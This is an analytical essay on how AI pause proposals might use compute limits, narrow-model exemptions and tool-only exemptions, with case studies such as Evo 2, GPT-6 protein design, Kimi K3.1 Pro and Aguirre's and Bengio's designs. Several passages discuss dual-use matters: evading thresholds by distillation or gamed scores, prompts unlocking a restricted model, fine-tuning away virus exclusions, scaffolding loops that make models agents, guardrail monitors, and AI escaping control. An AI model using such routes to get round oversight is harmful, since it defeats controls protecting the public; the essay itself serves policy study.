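Evo 2, a model trained only on DNA, is a good test of these rules because it is both narrow and very large. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, report that the larger version has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, each of them one letter of DNA. The estimate is therefore

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

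which is more than twice the limit in the MIRI draft and in Miotti's treaty. Without a carve-out, a developer could not train this model again under either.

The figure is approximate, partly because Evo 2 has an unusual design. Its developers also trained it on stretches of up to a million letters, and at that length the formula can leave out some of the computation. But the run would be legal only if the true figure were less than half the estimate.

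A smaller version has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, which gives about 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP. The MIRI draft would allow this version with the inspectors' approval. PauseAI's proposed ban at 10^25 FLOP would cover neither version.

A text model trained with about as much compute would receive the same treatment. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (2025) compares Evo 2 with Qwen3, a family of text models, partly because the largest models in the comparison used similar amounts of compute. The largest Qwen3 model it tests has 14 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. That model can write a computer program or a fraudulent email, whereas Evo 2 writes only DNA. Compute is a useful guide to ability among models of the same kind, but it can't distinguish the general model from the narrow one.

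Even the smaller Evo 2 might fall outside MIRI's list of approved methods. Brixi and colleagues used a new design, which at the 40-billion-parameter scale trained up to 1.3 times as fast as a standard one on inputs of 16,000 tokens and 3 times as fast on inputs of a million. They built it for biology, but it might also speed up training on text. The technical body would have to decide whether developing it was permitted research on an application or restricted research on general methods.

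Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to the US government. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The lower threshold makes sense if the main fear is misuse, because a model trained only on biology may become dangerous in that field at a much smaller size than a chatbot would.

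The table applies the three rules to a new training run for each version of Evo 2.

| Rule | Thresholds in FLOP | Larger Evo 2, 2.2 × 10^24 | Smaller Evo 2, 1.0 × 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Approval above 10^22, ban above 10^24 | Illegal without a carve-out | Legal with approval |
| Miotti's treaty | Regulation above 10^21, ban above 10^24 | Illegal | Legal with safeguards |
| Executive Order 14110 | Report above 10^26, or above 10^23 for biological sequences | Legal with a report | Almost exactly at the reporting threshold |

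The order could set a low threshold because reporting burdens a developer far less than a ban does. A pause could similarly require developers to report fairly small biological models, while letting them apply for a medical exemption for large ones. Regulators would then learn about small models that might be dangerous without stopping all of them.

### How the threshold weakens

A compute threshold is fixed, but developers keep finding ways to achieve more with the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend continued, after about two years a legal run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve as much as a run of 10^25 FLOP could at the start. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor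 of 7.2, according to the same estimate.

A newer version of Evo 2 with 20 billion parameters performs as well as the 40-billion-parameter version and runs twice as fast, according to *Evo 2*, the model's page on the software site PyPI. Training a model of that size from scratch on the original 9.3 trillion tokens would take about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Using slightly over a tenth less data would bring the training run below the ban's threshold.

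#### Distillation

Distillation means training a small model to imitate a larger one. *Evo 2*, an update from Arc Institute, the laboratory that led the model's development, reports that outside researchers distilled Evo 2 into a compact model for studying how DNA folds. This reduced the time and memory needed for later work by a factor of 500. The compact model serves a much narrower purpose, and the reduction applies to using it, not training it. Still, the example shows that a small model can keep much of a large model's usefulness for one task.

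Compute thresholds usually apply to each training run separately, so when a small model is trained on a larger model's output, the compute used to train the larger model doesn't count towards the small model's total. Suppose a developer trains a new model with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens written by an existing frontier model. The run takes about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, and under the MIRI draft the developer wouldn't even have to report it. Because the small model is new, the limit on post-training doesn't seem to apply to it either.

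#### Fine-tuning

Further training of an existing model on a small set of examples, known as fine-tuning, is cheaper still. Arc Institute reports that researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on the genomes of thousands of viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the 285 designs they tested worked. Each such genome has only about 5,400 letters. If someone fine-tuned the larger Evo 2 on 10,000 of them, one pass through the data would take

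6 × (4 × 10^10) × (5.4 × 10^7) ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP

A hundred passes would take about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly an eighth of the amount that the MIRI draft requires anyone to report.

This work could lead to treatments for infections that resist antibiotics, so the exemption protects a useful defence, but it also covers harmful fine-tuning. Brixi and colleagues excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from Evo 2's training data, and the model performs poorly on those that infect humans. A limit on compute would not stop someone from trying to reverse that exclusion through fine-tuning.

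#### Compute spent in use

A developer can also improve a model's results without further training, by running it for longer on each task. Brixi and colleagues used Evo 2 to design DNA with a particular pattern of regions that a cell's machinery could reach. They generated many short pieces with the model, scored them with other software and kept the best. The more pieces they sampled, the more closely the designs matched the pattern. OpenAI's o-series models, which work through a problem at length before answering, made a similar approach common for text.

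A limit on training compute doesn't cover methods such as prompting, which leave a model's parameters unchanged, and the MIRI draft expressly excludes them. Scher and colleagues write that if someone has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe in use, governments have to control its use as well as further training. In 2025 they thought existing models had probably not reached that point, but the case for relying on training limits gets weaker the longer governments wait.

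### Lowering the limit over time

Supporters of compute limits reply that governments can lower them. Miotti's treaty requires a review at least once a year, on the grounds that dangerous AI will need less compute as methods improve. Scholefield and colleagues report that Heim and Koessler think regulators may need to revise thresholds every couple of months. Under the MIRI draft, the director-general can change a threshold immediately for 30 days if waiting would be dangerous, after which the change lasts only if the United States and China agree. The technical body would also test newly trained models, so it could base revisions on what they can do.

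Lowering the limit can keep general models at a roughly constant level of ability, but it also restricts a growing number of narrow models. If the MIRI limit fell by a factor of three each year, it would reach 10^23 FLOP after about two years, and a developer could no longer train even the smaller Evo 2 without a carve-out. After about four years it would reach 10^22, where the reporting requirement begins. Hospitals and drug companies would need more carve-outs every year, even though their models had become no more general.

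The restrictions on research are meant to prevent this. If they slowed the gain in efficiency to 20% a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 13 years instead of two to match one of 10^25. Enforcement would be difficult. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice large secret projects, but a few researchers with ordinary computers could develop a new method undetected. They also warn that home computers would eventually become dangerous if efficiency kept improving at the old rate, and they consider monitoring home computers undesirable even if it were possible.

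The treaty's technical body could leave distillation off its list of approved methods, which would prohibit it in training runs above 10^22 FLOP. A revised treaty could also count the compute used to train a larger model towards the total for any smaller model distilled from it, although inspectors would have to trace where the training data came from. Fine-tuning that uses little compute is harder to restrict, because a limit low enough to stop it would also require university laboratories to get permission for ordinary work.

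### Applying compute limits to the four test systems

A compute limit would exempt the cancer-scan reader if it is a small model. An image model with 100 million parameters, trained on a million scans, would take about 6 × 10^19 FLOP to train if it divided each scan into 1,000 patches, treated each patch as a token and went through the whole set 100 times. That is less than a hundredth of the amount that requires a report under the MIRI draft, and below Miotti's threshold for regulation. The exemption is less certain for a reader built on a large general model. MIRI's draft would let hospitals keep it and let its maker refine it within limits, while Miotti's treaty would ban it if the underlying model had used more than 10^24 FLOP.

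For biological design models, the same limit can be both too strict and too loose. It would stop a developer from training a new model as large as Evo 2 to search for medicines, unless the developer got an exemption. But a small model that specialised in toxins might not even have to be reported. A lower threshold for models trained on biological data, like the one in Executive Order 14110, would cover more of the dangerous small models but also more of the useful ones, so it is better suited to reporting than to a ban.

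The autonomous vulnerability finder would mostly fall outside the MIRI draft's limits if its developer built it from an existing model. Connecting that model to software tools and letting it act alone takes no training, and the limits do not depend on autonomy. If the model had 100 billion parameters, the developer could also fine-tune it on about 17 billion tokens without filing a report. Attackers could do the same. Defenders who wanted a much stronger underlying model could not use more than 10^24 FLOP to train one, and the draft's carve-outs give them little reason to expect an exception.

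Both the MIRI draft and Miotti's treaty would prohibit a new frontier model, even if its developer offered it only to vetted defenders. Miotti and Wasil elsewhere propose letting a single multinational laboratory develop models above 10^24 FLOP, which would allow for such a model. An existing frontier model could stay in service under the MIRI draft, but the compute limits would not require its developer to keep vetting users. The conditional treaty could allow both old and new models if they passed audits, and the auditors could take the vetting into account.

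## Exempting models that do only one kind of task

A compute limit treats Evo 2, which writes only DNA, the same as a text model trained with similar compute that can write almost anything. An exemption based on breadth would let developers keep building models of any size that do only one kind of task, but they would have to stop building models that do many. PauseAI's note on cancer scans and Yudkowsky's exception for biology both rely on this distinction, and the summary of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act uses "a broad range of domains or tasks" as a criterion for what to ban.

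A model can do many things without doing any of them as well as its best competitors, so *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats frontier models as the most capable part of a larger general-purpose class. A rule that exempted only narrow models would therefore stop a cheap, mediocre chatbot as well as frontier models. Few drafters want that, so an exemption for narrow models makes most sense as an addition to a compute threshold. Models below the threshold would be exempt anyway, and those above it could continue if they were narrow.

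### How to measure breadth

A regulator could judge breadth by a model's training data, by the kinds of output it produces, by the number of tasks it does well, or by the purpose its developer declares. The same model is often narrow by one of these measures and broad by another.

#### Training data

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) defines a task-specific system largely by its training data. The developer starts with a task, collects inputs paired with the correct answers, and trains the system to reproduce those answers. For a system that reads medical scans, the inputs are scans and the answers are confirmed diagnoses. An inspector can check the data set, and if it contains only labelled scans, the model is very unlikely to have learned to write a fraudulent email.

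Evo 2 doesn't fit this definition, because it learned by predicting the next letter of DNA rather than by training for a particular task. To exempt such models, a regulator would have to base the rule on which field the training data came from, and that rule would be easier to exploit. The medical literature is mostly ordinary prose, so a large enough model trained on it would learn to read, write and reason in general, not only to diagnose. A developer could also use an existing general model to generate millions of "medical" examples and train on those.

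Sampling would catch cruder cheating. If 1% of the documents in a data set were general text, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Sampling wouldn't help against text that is about medicine but teaches a model much more than medicine.

#### Kinds of output

Output is the easiest of these measures to check. A scan reader marks images, a weather model produces forecasts, and a chatbot produces text. The measure also makes some sense, because people can state almost any task in words and a model that produces text can at least attempt it.

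Restricting a model's output achieves little if users can still ask it anything. If a developer limits a general model to yes-or-no answers, five answers can still identify any letter of the alphabet, because 2^5 = 32, so a simple program could extract a page of 2,000 letters with 10,000 questions. A sensible rule would cover a model's inputs as well as its outputs. It would also have to take into account where the restriction is implemented, because anyone who has the model's files can remove a restriction that is only in the surrounding software.

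#### Number of tasks

The number of tasks a model does depends on how tasks are divided. A program that looks for tumours in the breast, lung and liver might be doing one task or three. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) discusses a proposal to call a system general if it could foreseeably do ten or more tasks from an official EU list, but no such list existed. One candidate, the American occupational database O*NET, has 19,500 task statements and treats "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them as separate tasks. A coarser O*NET list has 300 activities.

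Competence has to count too. As Uuk and colleagues point out, a crude autocomplete program could in theory write a whole report, but it would do so badly. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a study for the European Commission, propose testing models in four areas:

- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- learning and abstraction
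- quantitative and logical reasoning

They would then combine the results into one score, and they leave the threshold and the type of average open.

Whether a model counts as general can depend on which average is used. Suppose a model scores 90 out of 100 in three areas and 10 in the fourth, and an average of 50 or more makes it general. Its arithmetic mean is 70 and its geometric mean is about 52, so it counts as general under both. Its harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low scores, is only 30, so under that measure it counts as narrow. A developer could then get a powerful model classed as narrow by making it perform badly in a single area.

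A graded scale would make such tricks less rewarding. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that has five levels of generality instead of just two categories, narrow and general. A regulator could set stricter conditions at each higher level, so a developer who moved a model down one level would escape only some of them.

Timing is a harder problem for a pause, because nobody can count a model's tasks until the model exists. Uuk and colleagues add that users discover some abilities only when they happen to try the right input. An inspector therefore can't use a task count to decide whether to let a training run begin, although the count can help decide whether a company may release the finished model.

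#### Declared purpose

An exemption is hard to base on the developer's stated purpose for a model, because the same model can seem general or narrow depending on how that purpose is described. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) gives the example of a language model that translates messages on a social media platform. The model looks very general if its purpose is "social media" and very narrow if its purpose is "next-token prediction". The paper instead calls a system general if outside users can ask it to perform a large number of tasks.

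The video game AI Dungeon shows why a system's label is not enough to justify an exemption. Its makers customised OpenAI's language model GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found prompts that let them use all of GPT-3's capabilities, as Uuk and colleagues recount. Calling AI Dungeon a game was accurate, but a pause that exempted games would also have exempted GPT-3.

A test that counts what users can request would have ruled out an exemption for AI Dungeon, because its players could type anything. But it would exempt a frontier model whose developer let users request only translations, even though the developer could lift that restriction later. The test therefore suits a pause on releasing products, while a pause on training needs a measure of the model itself.

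### The EU's line between general and narrow models

The European Union's AI Act already distinguishes general-purpose AI models from narrower ones. It defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can form part of many other systems or applications. The definition applies however a company markets the model, so calling it a game or a medical product would not exempt it. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

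The Act regulates general-purpose models and does not pause them. Developers have to keep documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must also evaluate it, report serious incidents and secure it. If a regulator wrongly classed a large weather model as general-purpose, the developer would have extra paperwork under the Act but would have to end the project under a pause. A pause would also have to leave out the Act's exception for research, because it would let a laboratory train any system it didn't sell.

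The legal definition sets no numerical threshold, and early drafts confused companies. Uuk and colleagues cite a survey about one draft in which 45% of European start-ups said their systems were general-purpose and another 13% weren't sure.

In July 2025 the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supplied a working test with two parts. A model should count as general-purpose if

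- its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, and
- it can generate language, as text or as audio, or can turn text into images or video.

Text includes computer code. The Commission put language on the list because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it thinks no other type of output gives them such a wide range of abilities. It accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality but chose it because developers can estimate it fairly easily. The draft guidelines had set the figure at 10^22 FLOP, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, and described benchmarks as "too immature" to classify models reliably.

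A model that meets both parts of the test still falls outside the law if it does only a narrow set of tasks. The guidelines give eight examples, each trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. A model also counts as general-purpose if it fails the test but does an exceptionally wide range of tasks.

| What the model does | Produces a listed output? | Why it is outside |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribes speech | Yes, text | Narrow set of tasks |
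| Reads text aloud | Yes, speech | Narrow set of tasks |
| Makes music from prompts and lyrics | Yes, sung words | Narrow set of tasks |
| Makes sound effects | Yes, but only poor speech | Narrow set of tasks |
| Sharpens images | Yes, according to the guidelines | Narrow set of tasks |
| Fills in damaged or missing parts of images | Yes, according to the guidelines | Narrow set of tasks |
| Plays chess or video games | No | No listed output, and narrow |
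| Models weather or physical systems | No | No listed output, and narrow |

The guidelines count the two image models as meeting the test because they can generate images, but the test lists only models that turn text into images, and an image sharpener starts from another image. On a strict reading, they would fail the test for lack of a listed output, as the chess and weather models do, but they are exempt either way. All eight exemptions also depend on the model being unable to do anything else well, so a transcription model that could also answer questions might lose its exemption.

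Evo 2 was trained with well over 10^23 FLOP, but DNA is not a listed output, so it most resembles the weather model in the table. The law would not cover Evo 2 unless a regulator decided that its range of tasks was exceptional. Bengio and colleagues, who class Evo 2 as general-purpose, might argue that it is. The EU's test focuses on language because language lets a model do a wide range of tasks. It was not designed to determine whether a DNA model is dangerous, and a model with a narrow range can still do a great deal of harm.

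The law may still cover a general model after it has been specialised. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that a model can still be general-purpose after its developer has fine-tuned it for a specific task. A scan reader made from a chatbot could therefore count as general-purpose if it kept the chatbot's other abilities.

The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The European Commission expects to assess individual cases as they arise. Waiting for a case-by-case assessment is tolerable when classifying a model as general-purpose only means more paperwork for its developer. Under a pause, a company about to spend millions on a training run that might be illegal would want a ruling in advance.

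### Narrow models that can do harm

The drug-discovery experiment that the Future of Life Institute cited in 2023 is still the best-known case of a narrow model with a dangerous use. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) described it in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. Their software proposed molecules and scored them, normally giving lower scores to those likely to be toxic. For a conference on weapons control, they changed the scoring to reward toxicity instead.

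In under six hours, the software produced 40,000 molecules that scored above the threshold the researchers had set. Some were known chemical warfare agents. Others were new, and the software predicted that they would be more toxic than the known ones. The researchers made none of the molecules, so that prediction is untested. Making a chemical weapon also takes skill and materials that software can't provide.

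This software counts as narrow by any of the measures above. It learned from data on molecules, produced only molecules, did one task and had an honest medical purpose. An exemption for narrow models would have covered it both before and after the change.

In 2025, genome models extended the risk from molecules to whole viruses. King and colleagues (2025), in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, used Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. About 6% of these designs worked, as mentioned earlier. A mixture of the new viruses overcame the resistance of three bacterial strains to the natural virus on which the researchers had based their designs.

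Brixi and colleagues left viruses that infect people out of Evo 2's training data so that the same method would not work on them. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether further training could undo this exclusion. They trained Evo 2 on excluded kinds of virus, and it became better at predicting the sequences of related viruses it had not seen. The gain was partial, and predicting a sequence is much easier than designing a virus that works. Still, the exclusion is a weaker safeguard for a model that anyone can download and retrain than for one that stays on its developer's machines.

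Urbina and colleagues came across another weakness of leaving data out when their software proposed nerve agents that were not in its training data. A model that has learned the general pattern can sometimes infer missing items from related data, so a regulator would have to test the finished model rather than assume it lacks an ability because the relevant data was left out.

A rule could still exempt biological models on condition that developers leave the most dangerous data out of training, which would be better than an exemption based on breadth alone. This condition gives the regulator something to check before training, and it hinders vaccine and drug research less than a ban would. It would still hinder some of that research, because researchers who work on vaccines against human viruses are among those who would most want a model that performs well on those viruses.

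### General models that do narrow work

Breadth is a weaker dividing line when general models can also do specialized medical work. Such work was mostly limited to specialized models when OpenAI trained GPT-4b micro, a separate model for proteins. By November 2026, the company's general models could do some of the same work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes how they designed proteins by reasoning and writing code.

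In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 designed very small proteins to attach to five human proteins, some of which matter in cancer and inflammation. A partner company, Onava, made 322 of the designs, and 35 of them (10.9%) attached to their targets. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one target accounted for 18 of these successes and another for just one. The model did much better when it redesigned parts of existing antibodies. In one set, 128 of 182 variants still attached to their target.

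Specialised models were still better in some respects and did part of the work. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), compares the 10.9% with the 19% that the specialised model RFdiffusion achieved in its original paper, though the two experiments used somewhat different targets. GPT-6.2 proposed the shapes of the small proteins, but a specialised model chose their amino acids, the building blocks of a protein, and two more selected which designs to make. Faisal reports that OpenAI's best internal model scored 0.38 at predicting a protein's full shape from its sequence, while a specialised model scored 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match.

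However, the advantage may be shifting from specialised models to general ones. 凤凰网 reports that in a computer test of designing proteins around a required feature, 43.7% of the same internal model's designs succeeded, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. GPT-6.2 also placed small molecules correctly against proteins 93% of the time in a standard test, compared with 50% for a specialised system.

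An exemption for narrow models would have kept most of this work going in 2026, because researchers could have kept developing the specialised tools and designing proteins with them. The pause would still have stopped developers from improving the general models that now add to those tools. If general models keep overtaking specialised ones, the same exemption will protect less medical research each year.

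General models can also help people build narrow ones. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested a model that OpenAI released to a limited set of organisations in June 2026, with its biological content filters switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* records that the model did very well at reproducing published biological AI tools and running protein-design work from start to finish. A pause that left existing general models in use would make specialised models easier to build, including the few that should worry regulators.

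### Making a general model narrower

Instead of testing whether a model is narrow, a rule could require its developer to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by leaving certain material out of training. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a general model in the 3-trillion-parameter class that it released in October 2026 for anyone to download.

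In Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The model's predecessor, K3, had solved 33.3%.

The cut was worth making because it doubled the model's failure rate on the tasks, from 9.5% to 19%. But it reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. The released model is still far better at attacks than the one it replaced, and nobody can withdraw it.

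K3.1 Pro shares its base with K3 and differs mainly in post-training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so the cuts probably left intact most of what the model had learned in pre-training. More fundamentally, exploiting a flaw depends largely on understanding programs, which Moonshot wanted the model to do well. On a test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A company that removed everything useful to a hacker would have to remove most of what is useful to a programmer, which would also hurt security teams.

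Biology may suit this approach better, because the dangerous knowledge includes specialised facts that few other tasks require. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training, far more than safeguards added after training had withstood.

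This is more encouraging than the test on Evo 2, though the two experiments used such different models and measures that they are hard to compare. Nobody has yet found the limit of the resistance, either. By the usual estimate, training a model of that size on another 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, and the MIRI draft would let anyone use 800 times as much without filing a report. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool, so filtering protects best against users who don't know what to look for.

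Removing knowledge from a general model doesn't make it narrow in the sense that most pause proposals intend. Kimi K3.1 Pro can still write, plan and program, and people who want a pause because such systems might escape human control would have no reason to exempt it. Removing knowledge addresses only concerns about misuse, and only the kinds of misuse that the developer anticipated. It is useful as a condition for keeping or releasing a model, but if it qualified a model for a narrow AI exemption, almost any frontier model could qualify once its developer had removed some chemistry knowledge.

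### Breadth and the four test systems

The cancer-scan reader does well under every measure if its maker trained it only on scans. It could remain exempt even if it exceeded the compute limits in the last section, which would fix one fault of those limits. A reader adapted from a general model has a weaker claim to exemption. It would fail a test of training data and might count as general-purpose in the EU, although patients and doctors would see no difference between the two products. A regulator could reasonably exempt the adapted reader if users could submit only scans and the general model behind it was legal.

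An exemption for models that do only one kind of task is too loose for biological design models. It would exempt Evo 2 from the MIRI draft's ban, which would help medical research, but it would also exempt a model built to design toxins. If each task within biology counted separately, Evo 2 might lose its exemption, but the rule would tend to stop the more versatile research models and still allow the specialised toxin designer. Conditions on training data would improve the exemption, provided that testers checked the finished model and its developer didn't publish it for anyone to retrain.

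An autonomous vulnerability finder is useful to defenders but would not normally qualify as a narrow model. It usually runs on a general model, and the code it writes counts as text under the EU's test. OpenAI reports that Astra, a general model, can find previously unknown flaws and write attacks that exploit them, and that this ability can help defenders patch weaknesses. An exemption for narrow models would leave defenders with older tools, such as programs that feed software random input until it crashes, and with whatever general models remained in use. A developer could get the finder exempted by declaring a narrow purpose, but the developer of an agent meant for break-ins could do the same.

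The general frontier model for vetted defenders would not qualify for this exemption under any accurate measure of breadth, because it is valuable for doing many things well. Its developer could remove the knowledge that makes it dangerous, but the defenders applied for access to much of that same knowledge.

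## Exempting tools that do not act on their own

An exemption based on autonomy would let developers keep building systems that only answer questions, even very capable ones with wide knowledge, but would stop or restrict systems that act on their own. A chatbot can tell a company how to repair a flaw in its software, but an engineer still has to make the repair, whereas an agent can open the files, change the program and install the result. The exemption appeals most to people who fear losing control of AI, since a system that only answers questions depends on a person to act on its answers.

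### Aguirre's three properties

The most detailed proposal of this kind is Anthony Aguirre's plan for Tool AI. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes AI systems by three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and the ability to take on new tasks) and intelligence (competence at mental work). Many existing systems are strong in one or two of these. A Go program plays better than any human but can't do anything else, and a self-driving car acts by itself but only on the road.

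Aguirre thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that are strong in all three. He argues that people are so effective because only they currently combine them, and that a machine that did so at the level of top experts could replace people instead of helping them. Companies and armies would face pressure to hand decisions to such machines, because rivals that did so would move faster. The machines could also design their own successors. He compares the person nominally in charge to a chief executive whose entire staff works a hundred times as fast as the executive.

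This argument doesn't fully apply to a system that lacks one of the properties. A narrow system can't run a company, a passive one needs somebody to carry out its advice, and people can often catch a weak one's mistakes. Aguirre would therefore let developers keep building systems with one or two of the properties. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human, gives an auction-bidding bot, a small language model and AlphaGo as examples of the least troublesome kind, which have only one. Systems with two are more useful and riskier. They include "oracles", which know a great deal about everything but only answer questions. Aguirre doesn't claim that tools are harmless, and compares them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

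He would enforce the distinction with graded requirements. Most involve a safety case, which is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
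| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing that risk stays within set limits, a permanent off-switch and other safeguards |
| RT-4 | Above 10^27 FLOP in total, or 10^20 FLOP per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The cap on speed is unusual among pause proposals, and it matters most for agents. By Aguirre's rough estimate, a model like GPT-4 needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second to produce text about as fast as a person thinks. The cap would allow 10,000 to 100,000 copies of it to work together at that pace. Models that reason at length use far more, and he estimates that OpenAI's o3 needed around 10^20 FLOP per second to match human speed on one set of puzzles. He also counts a large model's training compute toward the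 total for any smaller model distilled from it, which thresholds that treat each training run separately leave out.

Until regulators are ready, Aguirre would rely on the courts. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, meaning that victims would not have to prove negligence. Victims could also claim the full damages from any company responsible, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability under a "safe harbour" if it showed that its system was weak, narrow, passive, provably safe, or trained and run with no more than a tenth of the compute allowed by the caps. Any one of these is enough, so an autonomous system could qualify if it was narrow, and so could a general one if it was passive.

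Aguirre names several defensive uses for tools. He wants the US government to pay for AI that rewrites existing software so that its security can be proved mathematically. Rewriting a country's software would take far more steps than people could supervise, but a proof would let them check the finished program instead of watching the AI write it. He also wants the government to fund security features in AI chips and proofs that an AI system has a working off-switch, and he suggests AI that traces where information came from, to help people tell truth from fabrication.

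### How a tool becomes an agent

The idea of limiting AI to tools is older than today's chatbots. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) for assuming that advanced AI would take the form of an agent. He pointed to Google Maps, which calculates and displays a good route but leaves the driving to the user. He argued that a much more intelligent system could likewise recommend actions without carrying them out.

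The writer Gwern Branwen replied in a 2016 essay that tools tend to become agents, for two reasons. A person who has to read and carry out every recommendation slows the system down, so competitors who remove the person gain an advantage. Agents can also become more capable, because a system that chooses which data to look at and which experiments to try can learn faster than one that waits for instructions. A law could counteract the pressure to remove the person, since laws often forbid profitable things, but it could not remove the agents' advantage in learning. A country that allowed only tools would therefore have to accept that they would be worse than agents at some tasks.

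A short program can turn a modern language model into an agent by repeating a loop:

1. Give the model a goal and ask what a competent agent would do next.
2. Carry out the answer, for example by running a command on a computer.
3. Add the result to the record and ask again.

The model still only answers questions. The surrounding software, called scaffolding, gives it a memory and a way to act.

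More reliable answers also make the loop more powerful. Aguirre points out that a task of 20 steps requires about 97% reliability at each step to succeed half the time. At 99.9%, a task of about 690 steps would succeed half the time, assuming that any error ruins the task. A developer who only wanted to make a model's answers more reliable would therefore also make it a better agent.

Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if someone can easily make it perform long tasks without oversight, and his safe harbour for passive systems requires them to remain passive "even under modest modification". This prevents a developer from selling an agent in two parts, a model and a loop that runs it, and calling the model a tool. But it also disqualifies most of the systems the exemption was meant to protect. In March 2025 he could cite GPT-4 as a system without strong autonomy. Leading companies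 now sell their general models for use as agents, so those models would fail his test.

Aguirre concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models that are bad at planning, or oracles that avoid answering questions about what to do. A model that is bad at planning would also be less helpful to a hospital preparing for an epidemic. A user might get around the oracle's restriction by asking what an expert would probably do in the same situation and then doing it.

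### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio is trying to design a highly intelligent AI system with no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI system needs three things to escape human control: intelligence, goals and "affordances", meaning the actions open to it. Removing any one of them should prevent most loss-of-control accidents. Their proposed Scientist AI would have no goals and very few affordances, so that if one protection fails, the other remains.

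The system has two parts. A world model proposes theories of cause and effect that could explain the evidence, and an inference machine uses them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. In symbols,

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)

where X is the question, Y a possible answer, D the evidence and T a theory. The sum runs over all the theories, so those that explain the evidence better count for more. If two plausible theories disagree about whether a drug is safe, the system should report its uncertainty instead of picking one.

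Each question has a single correct probability given the theories and evidence, so an ideal system could not choose an answer for its effect on the reader. A trained network only approximates this ideal. Bengio and colleagues also want the system to treat people's statements as evidence rather than fact, since people lie and make mistakes. To keep a forecast from influencing what it predicts, such as an election, users could ask what would happen if the system did not exist.

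One intended use of the Scientist AI is as a guardrail on agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and other software would block the action if that probability exceeded a set limit. The limit has to be lower for agents that act more often. If an agent takes 10,000 independent actions, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one causes harm is about 63%.

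Bengio and colleagues say a guardrail has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. A compute cap could therefore block guardrails for frontier agents along with the agents. The problem is smaller if the pause works, because developers would need guardrails only for agents that already exist.

The Scientist AI design does not prevent misuse. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could ask the system to help design a biological weapon, or run it in a loop to make it an agent. They propose using a second copy to screen questions and answers, which could work only while the developer controls access.

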